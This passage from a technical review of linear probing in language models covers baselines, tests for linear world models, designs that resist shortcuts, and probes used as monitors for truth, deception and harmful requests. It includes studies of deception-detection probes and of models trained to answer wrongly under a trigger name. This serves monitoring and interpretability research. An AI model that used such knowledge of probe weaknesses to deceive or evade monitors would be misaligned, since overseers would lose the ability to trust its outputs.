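*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a standard way to predict labels from word counts. Each prompt is represented by one number per vocabulary word, based on how often the word occurs, with less weight for words that most prompts contain. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these numbers. The study also tested classifiers based on pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. Its baseline was the best of these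 classifiers, which makes the test stricter than using the first one tried.

Word counts alone often achieve most of a probe's accuracy above chance. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) probed a Llama model for which of ten emotions a short description expressed. Guessing is right 10% of the time. A classifier using word counts scored 54.6%, and a probe on the network's best layer scored 63.6%, so word counts account for 83% of the probe's improvement over chance. The remaining nine-point difference is too large to be explained by random variation among the 800 test items. The probe's accuracy also rose from the input layer to the middle of the network, so the layers after the input contribute something.

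The gap varies a lot between properties. For sycophancy, meaning answers that flatter the user or agree too readily, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe on one model and 0.03 to 0.08 on another. Something as simple as word order could explain gaps this small. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a larger gap for sentiment, with 0.97 for activations and 0.83 for word counts, which handle phrases such as "not bad" poorly.

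In the same paper, a word-count classifier for toxic text scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500. A baseline therefore needs as many labels as the probe had, or it can be too weak.

A comparison with the input layer also depends on how the input vectors are combined. Barenholtz predicted death years from Llama-2's input vectors for names, and R² was 0.31 with only the last token's vector but 0.52 with the average over all the tokens. If the baseline uses only the last token, some of the later layers' apparent advantage comes merely from combining the tokens of a name.

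### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. In the paper's equivalent test, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a copy of BERT with random weights. The paper recommends testing every such finding against a randomised network, though it describes this as a minimal standard.

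The paper also suggests other comparisons that answer different questions, such as randomising only some of the layers or probing a partly trained network. Random layers can scramble information that was easy to read from the input vectors, so an untrained copy of the model may be a weaker baseline than the input layer.

The probe's penalty can distort this comparison too. Kutluozen and colleagues predicted the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from the activations of DINOv3, an image network. With a fixed ridge penalty, R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. But activations in untrained networks varied 14 to 29 times less, so the same penalty shrank their probes' weights much more. With penalties chosen by cross-validation, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so more than half of the apparent benefit of training had come from the fixed penalty.

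In another control, a linear probe on the raw images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, reached an R² of 0.995, higher than any pretrained network tested on these scenes. Training made the positions easier to read from the network than from an untrained copy, but they were still harder to read than from the pixels.

### Pain without a network

Barenholtz applied the static-embedding baseline to claims about inner states as well as to places and dates. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg made one of these claims in 2026, reporting that 25 language models have a direction for pain. Their main set has 200 first-person sentences, half about various kinds of pain and half about other things, such as fear, bad news or harmless bodily sensations. A typical pain sentence is "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:".

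To find the direction, they removed the directions in which the controls varied most, then subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences. A sentence's score is its position along that direction. Barenholtz followed the same steps using the average of each sentence's static word vectors in place of activations, and scored sentences that were not used to find the direction.

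| Input | AUROC, main set | AUROC, more templated set |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 |

The keyword scores come from an independent review, which concluded that the separation was not lexical. The results with static vectors show that this conclusion was premature. A keyword classifier trained on sentences containing "knife" learns nothing about "blade", but a classifier using static vectors can generalize between them because their vectors are similar. This matters with only 200 sentences, since the training vocabulary is limited. On the main set, static vectors close between 45% and 83% of the gap in accuracy between keywords and a language model, depending on the embedding and the model.

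Static vectors also reproduce the low cosine between the pain and fear directions, which had looked like evidence for a direction specific to pain. In the language models, this cosine averaged only 0.12. The recipe lowers the cosine by subtracting the control sentences, some of which describe fear. When Tagliabue and colleagues rebuilt both directions against neutral sentences, the cosine rose to 0.58 in the language models, and from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.61 in static vectors.

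The language models still have a real advantage in their higher scores on new sentences, although this partly reflects choosing the best of many layers. The clearest difference is in separating pain from intense but pleasant experiences. Static vectors did this with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71, while Tagliabue and colleagues reported a separation in every model. The models' pain directions also overlapped more with sadness.

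### Emotions that the story never names

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using short stories that the model had written. Their prompt banned each emotion's name and direct synonyms, so that the directions would capture the emotion and not the word for it, but it allowed all other words. Their example of a desperate character is a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife, all things that people write about near the word "desperate".

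The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used a replication in which a different model wrote the stories, covering twelve emotions. Its creator had discarded 493 of 1,300 generated texts, almost all because they named an emotion. That left 709 stories, and Barenholtz tested on the 188 whose topics were absent from training. Averaged static vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion.

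Barenholtz then built directions using only the static vectors of the twelve emotion words, without the stories. These directions still reached 0.75 to 0.80. Much of the signal therefore comes from words that lie close to the emotion's name in a static embedding.

Stories written to satisfy a ban might be unusual, so Barenholtz repeated the test on Reddit comments labelled using a set of 27 emotions. The average AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82, and it fell by only about 0.01 after Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

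The experiment shows that a lexical explanation is still possible even when stories are not allowed to name emotions. It did not test a language model on the same stories, so it can't show how much Claude's activations would add. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which a single quantity changed while the wording stayed almost the same, and an experiment with averaged word vectors cannot test those.

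Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models or inner states. Their advantage over static embeddings could come from richer word associations or from something different in kind, and these comparisons cannot fully separate the two. Static embeddings are deliberately limited in how they represent relations between words. They give "sharp" the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", so word associations in general could support higher scores than static embeddings do.

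### Why random features are enough

Kutluozen and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which affects any network with many units. Let z be a quantity that depends smoothly on the input x, such as an object's position in a picture. Now take many random functions ψ of the input, for example waves with random frequencies. For a broad class of smooth quantities, z is a weighted average over all such functions:

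z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)],

where ω picks out one random function and β(ω) is its weight. A network with d random features contains a sample of these functions, and a linear probe can average over the sample:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ β(ω_i) ψ_{ω_i}(x).

This works like an opinion poll, which estimates a population's average from a random sample. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where d is the number of features, K is the largest value a feature can take, and R measures how complicated z is in terms of these features. Doubling the number of features therefore halves the bound. The features are untrained, and the same ones work for every quantity in the class.

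The theorem proves that good weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will find them from its training items. It also requires z to be a smooth function of the input, as the position of a fish in a drawing is. Lyon's latitude is not a smooth function of the letters in "Lyon". Random features of a place name therefore can't supply its location, which has to be learned from text, beyond what spelling patterns reveal. As a result, the theorem weakens claims about what is visible in an image more than claims about stored facts.

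### Three tests of the representation itself

Because a good linear readout is easy to get, Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests for a much stronger condition, which they call a "linear world model." A network has a linear world model of some properties if its activations are a linear function of those properties plus a small remainder, so that the properties account for most of the variation in the activations.

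Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the activation f from the properties z:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

with W and μ chosen for the best fit. Suppose an activation has 100 numbers of equal variance, of which two are the properties and 98 are unrelated to them. An ordinary probe reads both properties perfectly, with an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is 0.02. Its maximum depends on the network, because r properties cannot explain more variance than the r largest principal components do. The researchers therefore also report the score as a share of this ceiling.

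Spectral concentration uses only those r leading components. It rescales them to equal variance and averages the share of each component that is linear in the properties. The third test trains a probe under one condition, such as one drawing style, and applies it under another.

To check the tests, they simulated a case in which they knew the answer. They drew pairs of numbers, passed them through 256 random waves and then a small network, and tried to recover the pairs from the network's output. One version of the network had random weights, and the others were trained to make the pairs recoverable, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table gives results for networks 1,024 units wide.

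| Network | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Reverse predictivity distinguishes the three networks, but the ordinary probe cannot. Spectral concentration separates them less well at this width than in small networks, where random weights score 0.31 or lower. In the simulated transfer test, which trained a probe on pairs near the centre of the range and tested it on the rest, random networks also performed nearly as well as the others once they were wide enough.

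DINOv3 fell in between. On the drawn scenes its reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy, and it reached about a third of its ceiling. Changing the drawing style lowered the correlation about as much for the untrained copy (from 0.51 to 0.23) as for the trained network, so the benefit of training remained.

A high score does not show that a network has learned anything, because an untrained network can score higher than a trained one. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple pictures of one object, untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the trained network. Position, size and colour account for most of the variation between such pictures, so a network that barely changes its input scores well.

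Low scores rule out only the linear world model. A network can encode a property faithfully along a curve, as language models do with the digits of numbers, and fail the linear tests. It can also encode the property in a direction with little variance. If one of a language model's 4,096 directions held the exact latitude of every city, reverse predictivity for latitude would be close to zero, even though this would be complete per-item encoding. Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration measure how much a property dominates the activations, and there is good reason for no single property to dominate in a general-purpose network.

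### Requiring the strongest surface classifier

Sometimes the property a probe is trained to detect is only which of two collections an item came from. In tests for benchmark contamination, for example, researchers suspect that a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. They can train a probe to separate those questions from others that the model cannot have seen, but the probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style.

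*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires two controls. The first reruns the procedure with random labels to catch errors such as leaks between training and test data. The second is the strongest classifier a researcher can build from surface differences. Its inputs are the model's averaged input vectors, counts of short character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and how predictable each text is to a different language model that has not seen the items.

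On WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark whose two sets come from different periods, this classifier was about 86% accurate without using the suspect model's later layers. Braun's protocol gives no verdict in such cases, whatever the probe's score. On text from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public corpus, the classifier scored between 49% and 52%, so the sets were well matched.

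Braun also found that subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can produce false alarms. In simulations without contamination, a test based on the difference should have raised an alarm 5% of the time. It did so 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features, as many as the activations, and 99% of the time when the baseline had 1,200. The larger baseline separated the sets just as well in principle, but its weights were harder to estimate from a few hundred training items. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison, so adding surface features to a baseline can make it a less effective control.

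A simple check is to compare representations of the same size. Barenholtz compressed Llama-2's activations to 300 numbers, the length of the static vectors, and R² for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. The model's advantage on places therefore did not come from its activations having more dimensions.

Braun's solution compares layers with one another, using weights that add to zero so that the baseline's score cancels out. But surface differences are also easier to read at some layers than at others. Braun estimated this pattern from two halves of the reference set and subtracted it, but the estimate varied more than the noise in the test itself. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The protocol detected no contamination, even in models deliberately trained on test questions up to 50 times. A baseline score is also an estimate,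 so a lead of a few points over it needs an error bar that covers the uncertainty in both scores.

### Equal scores from different sources

Defenders of a probing result can object that a baseline may match the network's score without working the same way. For example, static vectors might predict an emotion from typical vocabulary, while the network infers it from the events of the story.

The objection is correct. If a baseline matches the probe's score, that score is no longer evidence for a richer representation, but the match isn't evidence that the network has only word associations. Researchers have to compare more than scores to find out whether the two inputs contain the same information. One way is to use the combined probe of Hewitt and colleagues, whose score rises if the activations contain something useful that the baseline lacks. For places, Barenholtz instead removed from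 Llama-2's activations everything that static vectors could predict linearly. R² for latitude and longitude fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, but hardly changed when Barenholtz assigned the static vectors to the wrong places. The activations and static vectors therefore share much of the information the probe uses, although most of that shared information is about which country a place is in.

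In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) gives an example where much of the finding held up against a good baseline. Robbani tested whether the language model Mistral-7B places demographic groups closer together when their opinions are more similar. Each group combined two attributes, such as age and party. For pairs of groups, Robbani measured the distance between their answers to American surveys and the distance between them in the output of one of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

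The prompts differed only in words such as "Democrat" and "Hindu", so the similarity of these words could have produced the whole pattern. Word similarity alone correlated with the survey distances at 0.21 to 0.64, depending on the attributes. After Robbani controlled for word similarity, the attention head's correlation with the survey distances was still 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six pairs of attributes. For the sixth pair, race and religion, it was 0.23, which could be due to chance.

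## Probe designs that rely less on shortcuts

Held-out groups, control tasks and baselines reveal a shortcut after the probe is trained. Researchers can also try to prevent shortcuts by changing the probe's capacity, input or training data. Most of these changes prevent only some shortcuts. In particular, a probe that can't memorise items can often still detect their group.

### Smaller probes

Hewitt and Liang tested whether probes with less room to memorise are more selective. A linear probe for 45 part-of-speech tags has a weight matrix with 45 rows. They limited the matrix's rank by writing it as a product of two matrices, so the probe first compresses the activation to, say, ten numbers and then computes all 45 tag scores from those. In probes with hidden layers, they cut the layers from 1,000 units to as few as two. They also tried weight decay, fewer training sentences (4,000 or 400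 instead of 39,832), early stopping, and dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with selectivity in brackets. The last column shows the setting chosen for each probe after its selectivity was examined.

| Task and probe | No limit | Dropout | Chosen limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.1 (29.8) | rank 10: 97.0 (33.0) |
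| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.5 (4.1) | 10 units: 97.2 (16.6) |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.0 (6.6) | 90.4 (16.7) | weight decay: 91.0 (7.9) |
| Grammatical links, one hidden layer | 92.3 (−0.7) | 93.8 (0.7) | weight decay: 90.5 (6.2) |

Limiting a probe's hidden layer to ten units nearly quadruples its selectivity for part of speech and barely lowers its accuracy. Ten numbers per word can capture the regularities behind real tags, but they leave little room to store the random tags, which are a long list of unrelated facts.

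Dropout was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it did not help reliably. It slightly lowered selectivity for the part-of-speech probe with a hidden layer. For the bilinear probe, it did better than the chosen weight decay, although according to the paper the chosen settings beat dropout in all cases. Early stopping helped only the hidden-layer probes for grammatical links. Training on fewer sentences worked for part of speech but considerably lowered accuracy on grammatical links. None of the methods worked over a broad range of settings, so a researcher needs a control task to find a good setting.

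### Why small probes can still use groups

A group shortcut needs very little capacity. For the 1,000 everyday objects, it needs only one answer for each of ten groups, while the control task has a separate random label for each of thousands of words. Shrinking the training set hardly weakens the shortcut either, because a few examples per group are enough to learn it. Limiting the rank has no effect on a probe with a single output. For example, the latitude probe that adds up country directions is one vector, so it already has the lowest possible rank.

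Weight decay can favour the shortcut. In ridge regression, it shrinks weights least along high-variance directions, which may mainly separate groups. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the penalty has the same effect in logistic regression.

Their remedy is whitening, which rescales all principal directions to equal variance before training. They tested it on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the type of bird correlates with the background. Compared with using unprocessed activations, whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the combination of bird and background where the probe did worst. Standardising each feature separately, a common default in probing, lowered that accuracy by about ten points, leaving it 23.6 points below whitening. On MultiNLI, where negation words correlate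 with contradiction between two sentences, whitening made no significant difference. The method helps only if the correlated feature is among the high-variance directions, and negation may not be.

Whitening also does not stop a probe from using a group that carries useful information. Holstege and colleagues derive the whitened probe's weights for a simplified case with more dimensions than items, in which the property and the group each produce a signal of ±1 with equal noise. If the group agrees with the label 90% of the time, their formula gives the property's signal 46 times the weight of the group's when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 1.7 times when the standard deviation is 1. The group gets relatively more weight as noise increases because it still helps predict the label when an item's own value is hard to read.

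### Probing only some principal components

Another way to restrict a probe is to give it less input. Gurnee and Tegmark worried that probes with thousands of weights could memorise a lot. As a check, they projected the activations onto their largest principal components and trained probes with a hundredth to a thousandth as many weights, too few to memorise tens of thousands of places.

As they added principal components, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose much faster than R². They took this as further evidence that the network represents space and time explicitly. They argued that the top dozen or so components already contain the layout, and that the probe needs the rest only to convert it into degrees or years. But a handful of coarse regional features would have the same effect, because they would put places in roughly the right order long before the predicted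 distances were accurate. The first few components separated kinds of item, such as cities and landmarks, so the top components do strongly reflect groups. Restricting a probe to these components therefore prevents it from memorising items but still lets it use differences between groups.

The useful components may rank below the largest ones. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for deceptive answers on role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. They kept the 100 largest components of the role-play activations. A probe trained directly on each test dataset reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.95 with these components, so the components contained enough information to detect deception. The probe trained on role-play scored 0.61 to 0.87.

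They then searched for components that transfer. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on examples from the test dataset, but always fitted the probe's weights on role-play. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. On the two harder datasets, this raised the AUROC by 0.22 and 0.23, bringing it close to the AUROC of a probe trained on the test dataset itself.

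The search needs labelled examples of the new situation, which researchers usually lack. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried to find the same components with simple rankings. Ranking them by variance worked only on the easiest dataset. Ranking them by their weight in the role-play probe did no better than using the full activations. Even ranking them by their weight in a probe trained on the test dataset did worse than chance on one dataset.

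Their lists of components suggest why. Of the 15 components that the role-play probe relied on most, 11 were among the 20 largest, compared with only five of the 35 that the search picked for the three datasets. This fits the idea that a probe relies on large signals specific to its training data, although a search through 100 components with a few hundred test examples will also pick some by chance.

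A language model selected components better than the rankings did. For each component, it read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described the contrast, and rated how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. One highly rated component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. A probe on the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the harder datasets and from 0.606 to 0.662 on the other. These gains are 78% and 25% of those the search achieved. The study covers one model and one training dataset, so it is unclear how far the method extends.

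### Sparse-autoencoder features

A single principal component can combine several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate these concepts by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few directions. Researchers train them without labels to reconstruct activations accurately. Each direction has a feature, a number that gives its strength and is zero for most inputs. Many features respond to something a person can name.

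A probe on a single feature fits only a scale and an offset, so it can't memorise items or mix in correlates. But the feature may represent a group, like the English counties feature mentioned earlier, or may already be a mixture.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used Google's Gemma 2 model, autoencoders with about 131,000 features, and 2,000 questions about short passages. On new questions of the same kind, the best features were about 80% accurate, and a linear probe on the activations was about 90% accurate.

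Neither the features nor the linear probe transferred consistently to other kinds of question. On questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, a few features worked well but the linear probe did badly. On yes/no questions, the features did badly. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on the original kind of question, but did not beat the best single feature on new kinds.

For every dataset, some feature reached more than 80% accuracy, but the search on the original questions often missed it. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good features exist and that the standard search fails to find them. But these features may not be as good as their accuracy suggests, because a high score on one dataset can also come from a shortcut. For example, a feature that detects famous names would separate the celebrity questions almost perfectly without indicating answerability in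 general.

In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues that tested probes on new combinations of concepts, probes on sparse-autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over probes on the activations, and more training data did not change this. The main cause was that the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions.

A slower method, which learns the directions differently and then solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation, was 92% accurate on the new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. This advantage held only with up to 500 concepts, and the slower method was less accurate than the linear probe when there were thousands. On eight text-classification tasks with real activations from a small Gemma model, average accuracy was 94.6% for autoencoder features, 95.6% for the activations themselves and 95.8% for the slower method. Those tasks did not include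 new combinations of concepts.

### Balancing labels within groups

Changing the training data addresses the group shortcut more directly. If positives and negatives are equally common in every group, group membership no longer predicts the label. The near misses that Sommerauer and Fokkens collected, such as vehicles without wheels, bring the data closer to this balance.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on activations from 100 comedies and 100 thrillers to predict whether a film ends happily. Of these films, 90 comedies and 10 thrillers end happily. Each activation contains an ending signal, which is 0.5 for a happy ending and −0.5 for an unhappy one, and a genre signal, which is 1 for comedies and −1 for thrillers. The probe's weights are the average activation of the happy films minus that of the unhappy ones, and it predicts a happy ending when its output is positive.

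The ending signal differs by 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 between happy and unhappy films. The average genre signal is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8 for happy films and −0.8 for unhappy ones, a difference of 1.6. The probe therefore gives genre more weight than the ending and gets every happy thriller and unhappy comedy wrong.

Now the researcher keeps only 10 happy and 10 unhappy films of each genre, so half of each group are comedies. The average genre signal is zero in both groups, so the probe no longer uses genre. The table also includes a network that encodes genre but not the ending.

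| Network encodes | Training films | Weights (ending, genre) | Accuracy, original mix | Accuracy, balanced films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre only | all 200 | (0, 1.6) | 90% | 50% |
| Genre only | 40 balanced | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Genre and ending | all 200 | (1, 1.6) | 90% | 50% |
| Genre and ending | 40 balanced | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |

A probe trained on all 200 films scores the same on both networks, but a probe trained on the balanced films succeeds only if the network encodes the ending. The test films need balancing too, because real activations are noisy and the probe would keep a small genre weight of random sign even after balanced training. On the genre-only network, that weight would give the probe an accuracy of about 90% or 10% on the original mix, depending on the sign.

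For a number such as latitude, the equivalent is to train the probe to predict each place's deviation from its country's average. Barenholtz's method subtracts country codes to remove country information from the activations instead of the labels.

Balancing removes only shortcuts based on groups that the researcher has thought of. Among comedies, for example, romantic ones may end happily more often than dark ones, and the probe can use that. Balancing may also fail to fully remove the shortcuts it targets. Holstege and colleagues tested Deep Feature Reweighting, an existing method that fits a linear probe to a group-balanced subset of the data, and found that whitening still improved its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

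Instead of discarding films, researchers can give each exception nine times the weight of a typical film. This has the same effect on the difference of means as discarding them. But it doesn't change the boundary found by a logistic regression trained to convergence without a penalty on separable data, because that boundary has the largest margin, which depends on the positions of the nearest items and not on their weights.

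Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, keep the unbalanced data and change the probe. They fit one direction shared by all groups, plus a correction for each group at right angles to it. The corrections are there because a network may encode a property somewhat differently in each group, such as grammatical number in simple sentences and in sentences with relative clauses. The shared direction can be used without knowing an item's group. Group and label were strongly linked in the training data, and the test data weakened, removed or reversed that link. Across four language models, the method was more accurate than ordinary probes and than methods that use group labels to force a single direction to work equally well in every group.

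### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is an extreme form of balancing. It consists of two inputs that differ in the property and as little else as possible. If s is everything their activations share and δ is the effect of the property, the activations are s + δ/2 and s − δ/2, and their difference is δ. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that topic, group and most of the wording cancel. Anything that always changes along with the property stays in the difference. For example, if every negative example contains the word "not", the difference also includes the effect of that word.

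*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested contrast pairs on models trained to make systematic errors. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a wrong rule, such as adding one to the first digit of a sum, when it mentioned Bob. The truth and what the model is about to say agree on Alice's prompts but differ on Bob's, so a probe trained only on Alice's prompts can succeed by detecting either one.

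To make a pair, the researchers added each of the two possible answers to the same question. They gave a logistic regression both activations and measured how much of the gap it closed between a low and a high reference score:

recovered share = (AUROC − low)/(high − low).

The low score came from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers on his own prompts, and the high score came from a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. On Bob's prompts, the paired probe recovered 89% of the gap between these two scores. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with low and high scores of 0.53 and 0.87.

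Pairing explains only part of the improvement. In the harder test, logistic regression without pairs already recovered 68%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, because the paired probe used two activations and read them at the answer instead of at the end of the question.

The choice of layer also mattered, because probes in later layers sometimes followed what the model would say instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's lead over chance on familiar data was at least 95% of the best layer's. This rule requires no examples of Bob's prompts, so researchers can apply it before they know how a probe will fail.

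### More kinds of training data

Pairing and balancing the training data cannot help a probe with items that look unlike anything in that data. The usual advice is to train on more kinds of items. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how much this variety matters for three properties of conversations: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful to a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

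Language models wrote the training conversations, and each property had four to six test sets covering different kinds of conversation. Checkervarty tracked how the AUROC rose with the number of training samples and recorded the half-gain size, which is the number of samples at which the probe had made half of its eventual improvement.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
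| Kinds of conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Median half-gain size overall | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| Half-gain size, training on the tested kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| AUROC, training on one kind and testing on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Within one kind of conversation, the three properties take about equally little data to learn, but they differ in how well training on one kind transfers to the others. For example, a probe trained to spot needless refusals may learn what refusals sound like, which doesn't help it detect a reply that contradicts a document. When trained on all six kinds, the instruction probe needed about five times as many samples as when trained only on the kind it was tested on.

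The test sets for instructions, and most of those for harmful replies, pair one prompt with two different replies, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance on these pairs. The high-stakes test sets have no such pairs, because the stakes depend on the situation rather than the reply. Two of these four sets consist of medical texts, so shared vocabulary could account for part of the excellent transfer.

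Checkervarty also gives a rule of thumb for estimating the total need from generated data alone. With K kinds and an average AUROC of T from one kind to another, the training set needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many samples as a single kind does. The factor is 1 if every kind prepares the probe fully for the others and K if transfer is at chance. On real conversations, the estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 test sets. For instructions it gives a factor of 3, less than the measured five.

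### Difference of means or logistic regression

The film probe used the difference between two averages, also called the mass-mean direction. This method gives weight to everything that differs on average between positives and negatives, including genre. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, can leave genre out if it adds nothing to the prediction once the ending is included. An unpenalised logistic regression fitted to all 200 films would give genre no weight and classify every film correctly. This works because the example has only two dimensions. With thousands, logistic regression can rely on genre and memorise the exceptions, as in Puli and colleagues' experiments.

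The choice makes little difference when the classes are well separated. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two directions for compassion had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in one model and 0.98 in another. For honesty in the second model, where the classes overlapped more, the average was 0.80.

The difference of means depends less on the particular training items than logistic regression does. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split the topics in a dataset into halves and computed a direction from each half. For English text in one model, the average similarity between the two directions was 0.86 when they were computed by difference of means and 0.52 when they were computed by logistic regression. A stable direction can still be wrong, since both halves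 may link group and property in the same way.

Neither the difference of means nor logistic regression was clearly better on the quirky models. The difference of means transferred better from easy questions to hard ones but not from Alice's prompts to Bob's. When both changed at once, it recovered 69% of the gap and logistic regression 68%. The difference of means is an attractive choice with balanced or paired data, which contain little group signal for it to pick up, but on unbalanced data it picks up the group's full average difference.

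### What the designs cost

Some lost accuracy is desirable, because a probe that stops using a shortcut loses the points the shortcut gave it, but other losses are real drawbacks. Capacity limits lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but weight decay lowered the hidden-layer probe's accuracy on grammatical links by 1.8 points. Using a single autoencoder feature lowered accuracy on familiar questions by about ten points, and it requires training an autoencoder first. Whitening needs no extra labels, but it requires good estimates of thousands of variances and correlations. With few items, it can inflate directions that contain only noise. In Holstege and colleagues' experiments, whitening significantly lowered worst-group accuracy in only one comparison, by 0.8 points.

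Balancing discards data, and it discards more when the groups are more uneven. In the film example, it removed 160 of 200 films because every combination of genre and ending had to be cut to the size of the rarest one. If no thriller ended happily, balancing would be impossible. Balancing also requires group labels, as does fitting a separate correction for each group.

Contrast pairs require someone to write or generate two versions of every input. Such pairs may not exist for stored facts, since nobody can change Lyon's latitude without changing other facts about Lyon. Broad coverage takes few training samples only when training on one kind of item helps the probe on others. When the prompt used to generate the training data described the test conversations in detail, cutting the training set from 590 samples to 80 lowered the AUROC by at most 0.06 for high-stakes situations and harmful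 replies, but by 0.08 to 0.21 for instructions.

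## Probes for truth, deception and harmful requests on new datasets

Some researchers want to run probes alongside language models as monitors. A probe could flag a false statement, a lie or a dangerous request from the activations alone, with very little computation. But the text it monitors will often be very different from its training data. The items here are statements and conversations, and the groups are their topics, phrasings and source datasets.

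A truth probe might be trained on statements such as "The city of Lyon is in France" and "The city of Lyon is in Chile". Balancing the labels for each country, as Marks did, stops the probe from using a country's name as a sign of truth, but the probe can still rely on how often the city and country appear together in text. "Lyon" often appears with "France" and rarely with "Chile". A probe that detects only this association labels every such statement correctly, even for new cities in new countries, but it also labels the false statement "The city of Lyon is not in France" as true.

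### Negated statements

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on a language model's activations to predict whether statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote short, unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and added negated versions. They tested probes on datasets not used to train them, and concluded that large enough language models represent truth linearly.

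Garg checked how much of the probes' accuracy the wording could explain, using a classifier that sees only letter and word sequences. Within a single dataset, the classifier was mostly near chance, but it was 97% to 99% accurate on the number comparisons. It can learn, for example, that "ninety" before "is larger than" usually makes a true statement. When Garg trained it on number comparisons and tested it on translations, it was 49% accurate, compared with 97% for the published probes. This rules out shared wording as the explanation, but the test is easy to pass because number words and Spanish vocabulary have so little in common.

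Poulis and colleagues found that a probe's performance on negated statements depends on the layer. They trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly when the new statements were affirmative. On negated statements, AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning the probes ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. Probes in the middle layers could separate true from false statements of both kinds.

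A simple model explains the reversal. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the part of the activation that depends on truth is

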